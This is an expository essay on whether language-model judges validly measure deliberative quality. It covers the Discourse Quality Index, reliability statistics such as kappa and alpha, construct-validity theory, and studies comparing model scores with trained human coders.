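# Construct validity when AI systems score the quality of public deliberation

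## Deliberation, its hand-coded measures and the meaning of construct validity

Deliberation is discussion in which people who share a problem give one another reasons, weigh what they hear and look for a decision that everyone affected could accept. Deliberative democracy is the branch of political theory that holds that laws and policies gain legitimacy from such discussion as well as from voting. In the late 1990s political scientists began to measure how close real debates come to this standard. They wrote codebooks, or rules for turning text into scores, and trained people, known as coders, to apply them to speeches and transcripts. Researchers and online platforms now give much of this work to model judges, which are language models prompted to rate comments for civility, respect or justification.

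Researchers disagree about whether those scores measure what deliberative theorists mean by the terms. Some are satisfied if a model judge agrees with trained coders. Critics argue that the scores capture a manner of speaking, whether people or models assign them. Others doubt that there is a single standard to measure against, since theorists disagree about what good deliberation is. All of them rely on older work: a philosophy of argument, a few codebooks, and psychologists' account of what makes a score meaningful.

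### What deliberative theorists ask of public talk

The best-known codebook goes back to discourse ethics, a theory developed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) to explain how people can justify moral norms to one another once they no longer share a religion or a single way of life. Habermas based this justification on the procedure of arguing. Under his discourse principle, (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. His principle of universalization, (U), specifies that they must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general obedience to the norm would have for each person's interests and values.

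The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* defines "discourse" narrowly, as speech that aims at a consensus based on reasons. People enter it when everyday understanding breaks down and somebody disputes a claim. Participants accept, at least implicitly, duties to assert only what they believe and to justify it on request or give reasons for declining.

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, names four features that matter most in such argument: nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded, everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, participants mean what they say, and there is no external or internal coercion, so each "yes" or "no" depends only on "the unforced force of the better argument". He distinguishes the agreement he has in mind from a contract, which each party signs because the deal suits it. If one council passed a motion unanimously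 by trading votes and another passed the same motion unanimously through persuasion, only the second would have reached agreement in his sense.

In *Deliberative Politics in Action*, a study of four national legislatures, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues use a case from the Swiss Council of States as their model of high-quality deliberation. René Rhinow, a German-speaking member, had proposed in committee to write the principle of freedom of language into the constitution. Many French speakers objected, and he withdrew the proposal in the plenary session to keep the peace between the language groups. Steiner and his colleagues chose the case partly because Rhinow did not trade his withdrawal for votes on something else. Their example of the opposite extreme is Claus Jäger, who interrupted a colleague during an abortion debate in the German Bundestag to say that the colleague deserved a slap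 in the face.

Most speeches fall somewhere between Rhinow's and Jäger's. Habermas never expected ordinary politics to satisfy the ideal, which is one reason political scientists could treat it as the far end of a scale and ask how far a given debate falls short of it.

### The Discourse Quality Index

The first attempts to measure deliberation were rough. In 1997 Jürgen Gerhards scored coverage of abortion in two German newspapers. He rated respect on a five-point scale, but he recorded only whether a claim came with a justification, and he left out the common good. A few years later Katharina Holzinger studied nine mediation meetings about a waste incinerator in Neuss, separately counting the words and phrases that signalled arguing and bargaining. Neither tested whether a second coder would produce the same numbers.

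In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). They wanted a measure that was based on theory, used only observable behaviour, could be applied in different settings and gave reliable results. From Habermas and theorists close to him they took six requirements: open participation, justification of claims, concern for the common good, respect, an effort to find consensus (which they call constructive politics) and authenticity (the absence of deception). They dropped authenticity because a coder cannot see a speaker's true preferences.

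Coders work speech by speech. A speech is what one person says at one point in a debate, so if she speaks again later, that is a new speech. An interruption also counts as a speech. Coders score only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the body should or should not decide, and skip clarifying questions and asides. Steenbergen and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that a demand states what ought to be, and that discourse ethics is about claims of that kind. They coded a House of Commons debate on women's issues that ran for about five hours in February 1998 and found 56 speeches that contained a demand.

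For each such speech, coders go through seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or illustrations only; 2: one complete link between demand and reason; 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the least advantaged |
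| Respect toward groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicit either way; 2: at least one explicitly positive statement |
| Respect toward others' demands | 0, 1 and 2, as for groups |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: mentions and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs on another agenda; 2: offers a compromise that fits the present agenda |

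In the DQI, the level of justification measures how completely a speaker links reasons to a demand, not whether the reasons are true or wise. During the Commons debate, David Rendel called for separate taxation of men and women because it would help abused women find the courage to leave home. This is one complete link, so it is coded 2. Jacqui Lait hinted that parents who did not need receipts might spend a childcare allowance on washing machines, but the coders gave her a 1 because she offered no argument or evidence that they would. The link can be implicit, provided the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understood it.

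Some smaller rules also affect the results. The content codes can overlap, so one speech may get both a 0 for naming a group and a 2a or 2b. A single explicitly positive statement about a group earns a 2 even if criticism surrounds it, and one positive remark about a counterargument likewise earns a 3. Coders do not score respect toward demands when the agenda has only one demand and the speaker supports it. They do not score counterarguments when nobody has raised one and the speaker has not anticipated any.

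Here is an invented speech. A town council is debating a motion to close the High Street to cars all day on Saturdays. Mr Doyle, a shopkeeper, has asked the council to keep the street open because he would lose customers. A councillor replies:

> We should close the High Street on Saturdays. With the traffic gone, people in wheelchairs could cross without waiting for a gap, and they have been more patient with this council than we deserve. Mr Doyle fears for his shop, and he is right to raise it. So let us close the street from ten until two and leave it open to traffic for the rest of the day.

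Nobody interrupts, so participation is 1. The justification links the closure to a benefit (no traffic, therefore no waiting for a gap), which is one complete inference, so it scores 2. For content, the speech gets a 0 because it names a group, and also a 2b if the coder counts wheelchair users among the least advantaged, as most probably would. The praise for their patience scores 2 for respect toward groups. Mr Doyle demanded that the street stay open, and the councillor neither praises nor attacks that demand, so respect toward demands is 1. Mr Doyle's argument about lost customers is scored separately, and the councillor says he is right to raise it, so respect toward counterarguments is 3. The shorter closing time is a compromise that fits the motion, so constructive politics is 2.

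Small differences in wording would change these scores a lot. If the councillor had said that Mr Doyle would complain about anything, respect toward counterarguments would fall to 1. Respect toward demands would fall to 0, because coders count a negative remark about the person making a demand as disrespect for the demand. The justification score is already open to argument, because the last sentence of the speech could imply a second complete inference, that a shorter closure lets the shop keep its other customers. A coder who interprets it that way would score the justification 3.

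Researchers get a single score by adding up the categories that vary and correlate with each other in a given debate. In the Commons debate nobody offered a compromise or complained of an interruption, so those two categories did not distinguish between speeches. Steenbergen and colleagues added the level of justification, a yes-or-no mark for any appeal to the common good, and respect toward groups. The total could range from 0 to 6. The average speech scored just under 4, and the councillor would score 5.

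### A codebook that divides the construct differently

Stromer-Galley (2007), in *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, started from much the same theory but arrived at a rather different list of measures. She studied an experiment in which Pittsburgh residents discussed, by voice over the internet, what the city should do about its under-used schools. She coded each thought, meaning an utterance of one or more sentences that expresses an idea on a topic. A speaking turn that contains a greeting, an opinion about two of the school plans, a complaint about the sound and a thank-you counts as four thoughts.

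Her codebook has six elements. Coders record whether speakers elaborate on their opinions, what sources they draw on, whether they disagree with someone, how evenly turns and words are spread across the group, whether the talk stays on topic, and whether people engage with each other. Engagement is close to what other researchers call reciprocity, which means responding to what others have said. She looks for engagement in replies to earlier speakers, genuine questions, and remarks about how the discussion is going.

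Stromer-Galley's list includes neither respect nor the common good. The DQI has no category for sources or for how evenly people speak, and it gives no credit for disagreement, which Stromer-Galley treats as a sign that a group contains real differences of view. Stromer-Galley also counts a story or an example as elaboration, which turns a bare opinion into a reasoned one, whereas a DQI coder marks a conclusion supported only by illustrations as an inferior justification (code 1). This difference affects a lot of speech. In the Pittsburgh discussions, 84 per cent of the 3,482 expressions of opinion came with some elaboration, and personal anecdotes were the most common source, with 1,020 cases against 613 for the briefing documents that participants had just read.

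Her scheme would credit the councillor for giving a reasoned opinion and for responding to Mr Doyle. It might count the compromise as further elaboration, but it would not record the courtesy toward him. Both codebooks are sensible readings of the same body of theory, and anyone who asks a model judge to rate "deliberative quality" is choosing one of them, or some third reading, whether or not they notice.

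### Reliability and chance

Suppose two coders score the councillor's speech, and one gives the justification a 2 while the other gives it a 3. The frequency of such disagreements is a matter of reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. The percentage of cases on which coders agree is a misleading measure of reliability, though it is the most obvious one.

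Take 100 comments and two coders who decide, for each one, whether the writer has justified a claim.

| | Coder B: justified | Coder B: not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: justified | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A: not justified | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments out of 100. But each coder says "not justified" 80 per cent of the time, and two people with that habit would agree often even if they never read a word. By chance both would say "justified" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases and both would say "not justified" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, which comes to 68 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

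kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The statistician Martin Bland uses the same numbers in a textbook example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, then adds an observer who answers "no" to everything. That observer also agrees with Coder A on 80 of 100 comments, but the kappa is exactly 0. On a common scale published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Bland treats such bands only as a guide, because how much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used.

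Kappa also depends on how common the coded quality is. Suppose the coders again split on 20 comments, but this time agree on 40 as justified and 40 as not. Raw agreement is still 80 per cent, but chance agreement drops to 50 per cent and kappa rises to 0.60. So a low kappa for a rare quality may be partly due to its rarity, and comparing kappas across two forums can mislead if people give reasons far more often on one than on the other.

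Content analysts often prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the example the coders disagree on 20 per cent of comments. The expected disagreement is the chance that two judgments drawn at random from the pooled 200 differ. Since 40 of the judgments are "justified" and 160 are not, that chance is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199) = 32.16 per cent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.3216, or about 0.378, practically the same as kappa.

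For a simple case like this, the choice hardly matters. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two coders, when some coders skipped items, or when the codes form an ordered scale, because it can count a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and twelve items, the same data give an alpha of 0.743 if the codes are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced points. A reported alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researcher assumed. Steenbergen and colleagues also report an "alpha", but theirs is a different statistic, derived from the correlation between the two coders. Their coders agreed well on most of the seven DQI categories.

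High reliability shows that coders agree, but not that their scores measure the intended concept. A program that scored each comment by its number of words would return the same result every time, with an alpha of 1, but it would not measure justification. Reliability and validity can even conflict. Steenbergen and colleagues considered scoring respect on a five-point scale by the balance of positive and negative statements. They thought this scale was more precise, but coders had trouble applying it consistently, so they settled on a coarser measure.

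### What it would take for a score to mean deliberative quality

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to test for things like anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. Deliberative quality is also a construct, but of a discussion rather than a person. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something correlated with it. Cronbach and Meehl say the question arises whenever no single outside measure or fixed body of content fully defines the construct.

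Cronbach and Meehl's main example starts with a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Once someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case students would sweat less at the threat of losing money. To choose between the interpretations, researchers place the construct in what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and to observations, and then check whether the scores fit the network's predictions. For deliberative quality, the network would include claims such as that respect makes people listen, or that a good exchange of reasons leaves people with better-informed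 preferences.

Forty years later, the educational psychologist Samuel Messick extended the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, not of the test itself. A measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or too broad and respond to something outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). Measures usually have both problems. Messick also opposed splitting validity into separate types, from which a researcher might choose the most convenient. The five kinds of evidence below all bear on a single judgment about what a score means.

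Content evidence concerns whether the things a measure scores are relevant to the construct and cover all its important parts. Researchers gather it mostly by reading and thinking. The seven DQI categories include freedom from interruption, one of Habermas's four features of argument, but omit another, the requirement that speakers mean what they say. A sincere speaker and a bluffer who use the same words will therefore get the same scores. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out deliberately, because they judged that guessing at motives would add more error than it removed.

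Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. Some of it comes from within the DQI. Across the 56 Commons speeches, the level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect toward groups had correlations of around 0.8 with one another. This support is weakened by the fact that the same two people scored all three categories from one codebook. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that parts of a test should correlate only if the theory says they should, and it is not obvious why someone who justifies a position well should also speak respectfully of the people a policy would help. Respect toward demands correlated negatively with the other categories, from −0.43 to −0.83, in the nine speeches that coders could score on all five of the varying categories. A more persuasive test would have separate teams apply the DQI and Stromer-Galley's codebook to the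 same transcripts and compare how they rank the discussions.

Discriminant evidence shows that scores for one construct do not simply follow scores for a related one. Respect is related to politeness, but Steenbergen and colleagues caution against mixing them, because institutions impose codes of courtesy that reveal little about genuine respect. In the Commons debate, the Conservative MP Michael Fabricant called Labour's Barbara Follett honourable and "absolutely right", then said that she knew all about illegal discrimination because her own party had practised it. The coders gave him a 1 for degrading a counterargument. A scorer that responded to courteous phrases would have rated him much higher. Steiner and colleagues did not build their index from a list of respectful words because, they argue, the same term can show very different levels of respect in different contexts.

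Criterion evidence relates the scores to an outside measure that matters in its own right. That measure may come later, as when an entrance test predicts grades, or at about the same time. Steiner and colleagues did a study of the first kind on debates in the committee that mediates between Germany's two parliamentary chambers. They asked whether higher-quality discourse makes unanimous decisions more likely, and whether it leads to outcomes that do more for the worst off. A positive result supports the DQI, but a negative one is hard to interpret because theorists do not agree that good deliberation produces just outcomes, so the fault could lie with the index or with the theory.

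Studies that compare a model judge with coders belong to the second sort, with the coders as the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, the ratings are themselves a small and imperfect sample of the patient's behaviour, and the criterion may be no more valid than the test. They also allow that a new measure can overtake the old one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sense of hot and cold, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. In principle a model judge could overtake its coders in the same way. But the thermometer replaced touch because it gave steadier results, such as nearly constant melting points for a given material, and fitted into a theory of what heat is, not because it matched touch ever more closely.

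Consequential evidence comes from what happens when people use the scores. For Messick, harm counts against validity only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement, though critics sometimes read him more broadly. Suppose a city sorts comments on a housing plan by a justification score and shows officials only the top fifty. Tenants who argue from their own experience, with a story about damp or an eviction, end up at the bottom. If their comments give officials poor grounds for a decision, the scores are accurate and the city has a policy problem about whom it hears. If a story about damp is a good reason and the codebook doesn't count it as one, the measure underrepresents justification, and that flaw has harmed the tenants.

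Few researchers collect this much evidence. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists use the term "construct validity" freely but seldom do what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

Disagreement among theorists makes measures of deliberation harder to validate. Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper recognized the general problem, which is that a test can be publicly validated only among people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Steenbergen and colleagues saw that theorists of deliberation disagreed in this way, and based their measure on Habermas because one that tried to satisfy every theory would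 have been unwieldy and inconsistent. This gave them a clear construct to measure. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, a theorist who rejects Habermas has no reason to accept their validation and would have to carry out her own.

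## The case that agreement with trained coders is enough

Supporters of automated scoring want to treat a language model like a new human coder. A research group using the Discourse Quality Index gives a new coder the codebook, some practice transcripts and a batch of speeches that a colleague has already scored. If her scores match the colleague's, she joins the team. She doesn't have to show that the index measures deliberation, because its developers have already argued that it does.

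Those who think agreement is enough start from Steenbergen and colleagues, who tied construct validity to a measure's grounding in theory. Steenbergen and colleagues treated reliability as a separate matter, which they hoped to secure by scoring only observable behaviour and writing specific instructions. On this view, the hard theoretical work is over once the codebook exists, and coders only have to apply it correctly. A coder who has misunderstood it will disagree with the others. So if a model agrees with trained coders as well as they agree with one another, it applies the codebook as well as they do, and its scores are as valid as theirs.

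The DQI's restriction to observable behaviour strengthens the argument considerably. A model cannot tell whether an MP is sincere, but DQI coders never had to judge sincerity either. Nearly everything they use is in the transcript, which a model can also process.

### How well the first coders agreed

Two of the index's four developers, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, each coded the 1998 Commons debate on women's issues alone and wrote notes to justify his codes. They then met, reread the speeches they had coded differently, and argued until they agreed on a code for each. The reliability figures come from the scores they gave before they met.

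Both men picked out the same 56 speeches. They made nine judgments about each one, including three about the content of justification, and agreed on 461 of the 504.

| Category | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 100% | no variation |
| Level of justification | 73.2% | 0.615 |
| Content: group interests | 100% | no variation |
| Content: common good | 87.5% | 0.775 |
| Content: second appeal to the common good | 96.4% | 0.837 |
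| Respect toward groups | 87.5% | 0.746 |
| Respect toward demands | 89.3% | 0.844 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 89.3% | 0.559 |
| Constructive politics | 100% | no variation |

The overall figure of 91.5 per cent slightly overstates the index's reliability. Three of the nine judgments came out the same for every speech, so agreeing on them took no skill. On the other six, the coders agreed in 293 of 336 cases, or about 87 per cent.

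The two coders disagreed most on the level of justification, where they differed on 15 speeches, and on respect toward counterarguments. Five of their six disagreements about respect toward counterarguments were over whether the category applied to the speech at all. They agreed that it applied in only five speeches, so the rank correlation of 0.791 that Steenbergen and colleagues report for it means very little.

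These are good results for such subtle judgments, but they come from one debate and two people who designed the categories together. They are better evidence that the DQI can be reliable than that it is usually reliable.

The same group, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), write in *Conclusion and research outlook*, the last chapter of their book on parliaments, that successful reliability tests do not automatically make a measure valid. Their evidence for validity is indirect. They asked whether conditions that deliberative theorists consider important could explain why some debates scored higher than others, and whether the scores helped to explain what followed. If not, they would have concluded that the DQI did not capture the philosophers' concept. They found that such conditions explained much of the variation, and said they were encouraged but not certain. They also found that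 speakers who justified their own arguments well did not always respect other people's, so the group often had to analyse the parts of the index separately.

### Training a classifier on coded comments

The first attempts at automation used coders' work as training data. *DelibAnalysis* (Fournier-Tombs, 2018), a doctoral thesis that led to a journal article in 2020, studied conversations between citizens and elected representatives on Facebook and blogs in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The method turns each text into a list of word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the text by its discourse quality. A second algorithm groups texts by topic.

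Word frequencies are a poor fit for some DQI rules. The link between a reason and a demand can be implicit, so a speech that earns full credit for justification may use much the same words as one with no link.

*AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) trained 20 adapters for the language model multilingual BERT. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one task while the rest of the model stays fixed. Each adapter predicts how strongly one feature is present in a comment, on a scale from 0 to 3. Some features are standard deliberative norms, such as justification, respect and references to other people's arguments. Others are signs of incivility, such as insults and sarcasm, and one is storytelling.

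The training data were 13,069 German comments that trained coders had scored by hand. Most came from the Facebook pages of four news outlets, the rest from a public consultation on the future of public television. On a test sample of 130 Facebook comments, the coders' alpha was above 0.67 in every category and averaged 0.83. For the consultation it averaged 0.74, and one of the 21 categories fell below 0.67. These coders had not invented the DQI, so their results support the claim that people can learn to apply such categories.

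Behrendt and colleagues used lay readers' judgments to combine the 20 scores into one. Nine crowd workers, recruited to reflect a range of social and educational backgrounds, had judged whether each comment enriched the discussion, and the majority decided. Each feature's weight is the correlation between the coders' scores for that feature and the majority verdict, calculated on the 1,742 comments that had both. A feature therefore counts for more if ordinary readers tend to find comments that have it enriching. AQuA multiplies each predicted score by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5.

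Proposing a solution has the largest weight, at 0.40, followed by justification at 0.29. Sarcasm has a weight of −0.15 and unsupported opinion −0.11. Respect has a weight of only 0.007, and references to other users or to their arguments have slightly negative weights.

Suppose the adapters give the speech by the councillor who wants to close the High Street full marks for relevance, opinion, justification, a proposed solution, respect, and references to another user and his argument, and zero for everything else. Her AQuA score is then 2.89. If she deletes the sentence about Mr Doyle's fears, she loses all the marks for respect and for references to others, but her score rises to 3.02. Under the DQI, she would lose the top mark for respect toward counterarguments by making the same cut.

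Some of AQuA's weights are based on very little data. References to another user's personal characteristics have the third-largest weight, 0.21, which Behrendt and colleagues call surprising because researchers value engagement with positions rather than persons. Of the comments used to estimate that weight, 177 scored 0 for the feature and one scored above 0. Discrimination, for which eight comments scored above 0, has a small positive weight. That weight slightly raised the score of one of the three transcribed speeches that AQuA ranked highest in a citizens' discussion of migration, because the speech had the maximum predicted score for discrimination.

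The adapters also vary in how well they reproduce the coders' scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect classification, they averaged 0.78. The adapter for justification scored 0.69, while the one for relevance, which has the fourth-largest weight, scored only 0.37.

Behrendt and colleagues then tested the score on 1,121 new English comments, which they translated into German. It identified the comments that annotators had called constructive with an F1 score of 82 out of 100, though they chose the cut-off that worked best on those same comments. In the migration discussion, the lowest scores went to short questions, including one inviting a participant called Aurore to speak, although Habermas would want her to have that chance.

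The team deliberately weighted the features by lay opinion because they wanted the score to reflect the views of people who read and write comments. Coders supply the categories, but crowd workers decide what makes a comment good, and nobody asked them about deliberation as theorists understand it. Even adapters that matched the coders perfectly would not solve that problem.

### Giving a model the codebook

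*Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift in the field from classifiers that need labelled training data to general models that follow written instructions. General models suit the argument from agreement much better, because researchers can give a model the same codebook as a human coder and compare the two as they would any pair of coders.

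Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, gave OpenAI and Google models the DQI and up to 50 speeches that experts had already scored. Performance improved markedly with the first few examples and levelled off at around 25 to 50. Bosley judged the models comparable to human annotators on standard reliability measures. Bosley's error analysis found that some DQI categories still needed work, and Bosley suggested prompts that make the model reason at more length.

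Bosley (2024), a working version with the same title, covers a different set of models, chiefly GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2, and breaks the errors down by category. It uses about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress. Bosley recovered the experts' DQI codes from an archived website and matched them to the Congressional Record by hand. Four fifths of the speeches formed a pool of examples for the prompts, and the rest were used for testing. Each prompt explains the theory behind the DQI and the scoring rules, then gives the examples, the openings of up to four preceding speeches, and the first 3,000 characters of the speech to score. The cut-off could affect the scores of long speeches, since a second complete reason raises the justification score and may come after the first 3,000 characters.

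Without examples, GPT-4o's scores differed from the experts' by 0.67 points on average, and the other two models' scores differed by just under 1 point. With 25 examples, DeepSeek Coder 2's average difference fell to about 0.43 points. GPT-4o and the third model needed 50 examples to come close to that.

Error differed a lot by category. It was near zero for participation and fell below half a point for constructive politics with 25 examples. For respect toward counterarguments, the category with the lowest kappa in 2003, DeepSeek Coder 2's error stayed at around 0.9 even with about 20 examples. For the level of justification, extra examples increased error in every model except GPT-4o.

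Whether this amounts to human performance depends on the benchmark. Bosley took the alpha of 0.7 to 0.8 that DQI coders typically reach in the literature and converted it into points of error. On a scale from 0 to 4, an average error of 1 is a quarter of the range, so Bosley treats it as a reliability of 0.75. But this conversion doesn't correct for chance. If the experts' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4, a program that answered 2 every time would be off by 1.2 on average. Its converted reliability would be 0.70, but its kappa would be 0. Several DQI scales are also shorter than 0 to 4, so an average error of 1 is more than a quarter of their range.

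The best models beat Bosley's benchmark comfortably, so the conclusion may still be right. Exact agreement with the experts is a stricter test, and it peaked at 68 per cent. Steiner and Steenbergen reached 73 per cent on their hardest category, though Bosley's scales have more steps, which makes exact matches harder.

Testing the argument requires two people and a model to score the same texts. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) ran such a test on 200 contributions to Commons debates on public safety. Liu kept three DQI categories and rewrote their scales. A trained collaborator and Liu independently coded every contribution, as did four language models. Each model scored each contribution five times. Liu took the median of each model's scores, then the median across models.

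| Category | Two coders | Models and lead coder |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Liu had decided in advance that the models could stand in for a coder if their agreement with the lead coder was within 0.10 of the agreement between the two human coders. The models met this standard in all three categories, with the whole confidence interval for the difference inside the margin each time. This result is the most direct support for the case so far.

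The figures are values of Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, which stays high when one code is much more common than the rest. The two coders who agreed on 80 of 100 comments and had a kappa of 0.375 would have an AC1 of about 0.71. The 0.94 for respect may therefore be partly due to speeches that mention a group neutrally and all get the middle code. That would not affect the comparison between people and models, since Liu used the same statistic for both. But Liu was the lead coder, so the test shows that the models can reproduce the codes of the person who wrote the codebook.

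People and models again did worst on counterarguments. Liu attributes this to the codebook's wording and recommends using the models for that category only as a second coder alongside a person.

### Eight annotators and one model

In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of eight research assistants rather than one expert. They used 30 statements, half by men and half by women, from an event on climate change and voting systems. The event was held on Stanford's online deliberation platform, where small groups talk by video and software manages the queue of speakers. The assistants and GPT-4 saw each statement with everything said before it on the same topic. They rated it from 1 to 5 on whether it offered justification, whether it was novel, whether it built on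 earlier statements, and whether it would improve the discussion to come.

The team measured agreement among the assistants by comparing the spread of their ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. By the statistic's usual labels, agreement was weak for novelty and for improving the discussion, and moderate for the other two. The 0.52 for justification means that a typical assistant was about one point from the group's average on a five-point scale.

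To compare GPT-4 with a person, the researchers set one assistant aside, averaged the ratings of the other seven, and checked whether GPT-4 or the assistant came closer to that average. They repeated this for every assistant, then for every pair and group of three, averaging the ratings within each pair or group. GPT-4 did better than single assistants on all four criteria. Pairs did better than GPT-4 on justification but not on the other three, and groups of three did better on all four. The assistants also graded ratings and their written explanations without knowing who or what had produced them, and gave GPT-4's higher marks than one another's.

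For an organiser choosing between GPT-4 and a single student assistant, this is a strong argument for GPT-4, which rated a 45-minute discussion for under four dollars. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 measures the quality of deliberation. The target is an average, and averages are rarely extreme, so a rater who gives middling scores will often be closer to it than a person who uses the whole scale, even if that person considered more carefully what the speaker meant.

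The label on the first criterion is a more serious problem. Annotators judged "justification" by whether the statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", a question the researchers adapted from work on assessing students in online courses. Even if GPT-4 had matched the assistants on every statement, its "justification" score would have measured what DQI coders mark as inferior justification.

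Gelauff and colleagues then used the scores to evaluate their own platform, which sends pop-up messages to people who have been silent for three minutes and skips some at random for comparison. The messages raised the share of people who asked to speak within 30 seconds from 6.4 to 10.4 per cent. GPT-4 rated the resulting statements about as highly as those that followed a skipped message, and the team concluded that the messages brought in more ideas without lowering quality. The increase in requests was counted directly, but the conclusion about quality holds only if the ratings measure quality.

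### What the argument assumes

The literature gives the case mixed support. Gillespie and Goddard (2023), in *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, reviewed 67 studies of online discussion and found 123 text-based measures, such as counts of disagreement, incivility or justifications. They compared these with six qualities that deliberative theory requires, namely civility, rationality, constructiveness, equality, interactivity and orientation to the common good. The measures had high construct validity for only civility and rationality. Their criterion validity was low, and their reliability was moderate to low.

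A measure can have good construct validity but poor criterion validity. For example, counting insults is clearly related to civility, but the count may not match any independent judgment of how civil a discussion was. The argument from agreement depends on coders agreeing with each other, so the reported inconsistency in coding is a problem for it. Liu attributes much of this inconsistency to measures with too many abstract criteria, which is part of the reason for the three-category codebook.

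The case depends entirely on the assumption that the coders' scores are valid, and agreement alone cannot establish that. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) accept this point in *From DQI to C-DQI*. They let models write the codebook as well as apply it, and check the resulting scores against separate ratings of the same discussions.

Even if the coders' scores are valid, a model does not automatically inherit their validity. Suppose the coders' scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true deliberative quality, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the coders'. If the two correlations are a and b, the model's correlation with true quality must lie within

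ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here is 0.49 ± 0.51. The model could be a perfect measure of deliberative quality or have no connection with it at all. With correlations of 0.9 the range narrows to between 0.62 and 1.

A supporter can reply that the same arithmetic applies to a second human coder, and that nobody distrusts her because of it. That is true, but people trust her because they assume she reached her scores by understanding the speech, so that her mistakes are slips and not a different way of scoring. Extending the same trust to a model requires evidence beyond agreement. The indirect test that Steiner and colleagues ran would be a natural way to get it. If model scores for the same parliaments varied with the same conditions as the coders' scores did, the case that the model's scores share the validity of the coders' scores would be much stronger.

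A study from another field gives direct evidence that trained coders can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), a separate team at the University of Washington, had three trained people and five language models label 2,560 messages from school teachers with a 72-item codebook. The people's labels overlapped with one another's far more (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the models' (0.30), so by the usual standard of agreement with trained coders, the models had failed. The researchers then showed pairs of label sets to an education expert who did not know who or what had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's 51.5 per cent of the time, a difference from an even split that is well within chance. For several codes, the expert rejected the reading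 that the human coders shared and preferred the models'.

This result helps supporters of automated scoring because it suggests that a model can be as good as trained coders while disagreeing with them, but it also removes the reason for using agreement as the test. The study shows that agreement among DQI coders would not reveal a shared bias of this kind. It does not show that they have one, because the teachers' messages were not deliberation and one expert's preferences are a weak standard.

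## The case that scores record manner of speech, not deliberation

DQI coders judge almost entirely from the transcript, which makes it easy to replace them with a language model. Critics argue that a transcript shows how people talk, but deliberation is a change in how people reason together, and much of that change happens in the minds of people who are not speaking.

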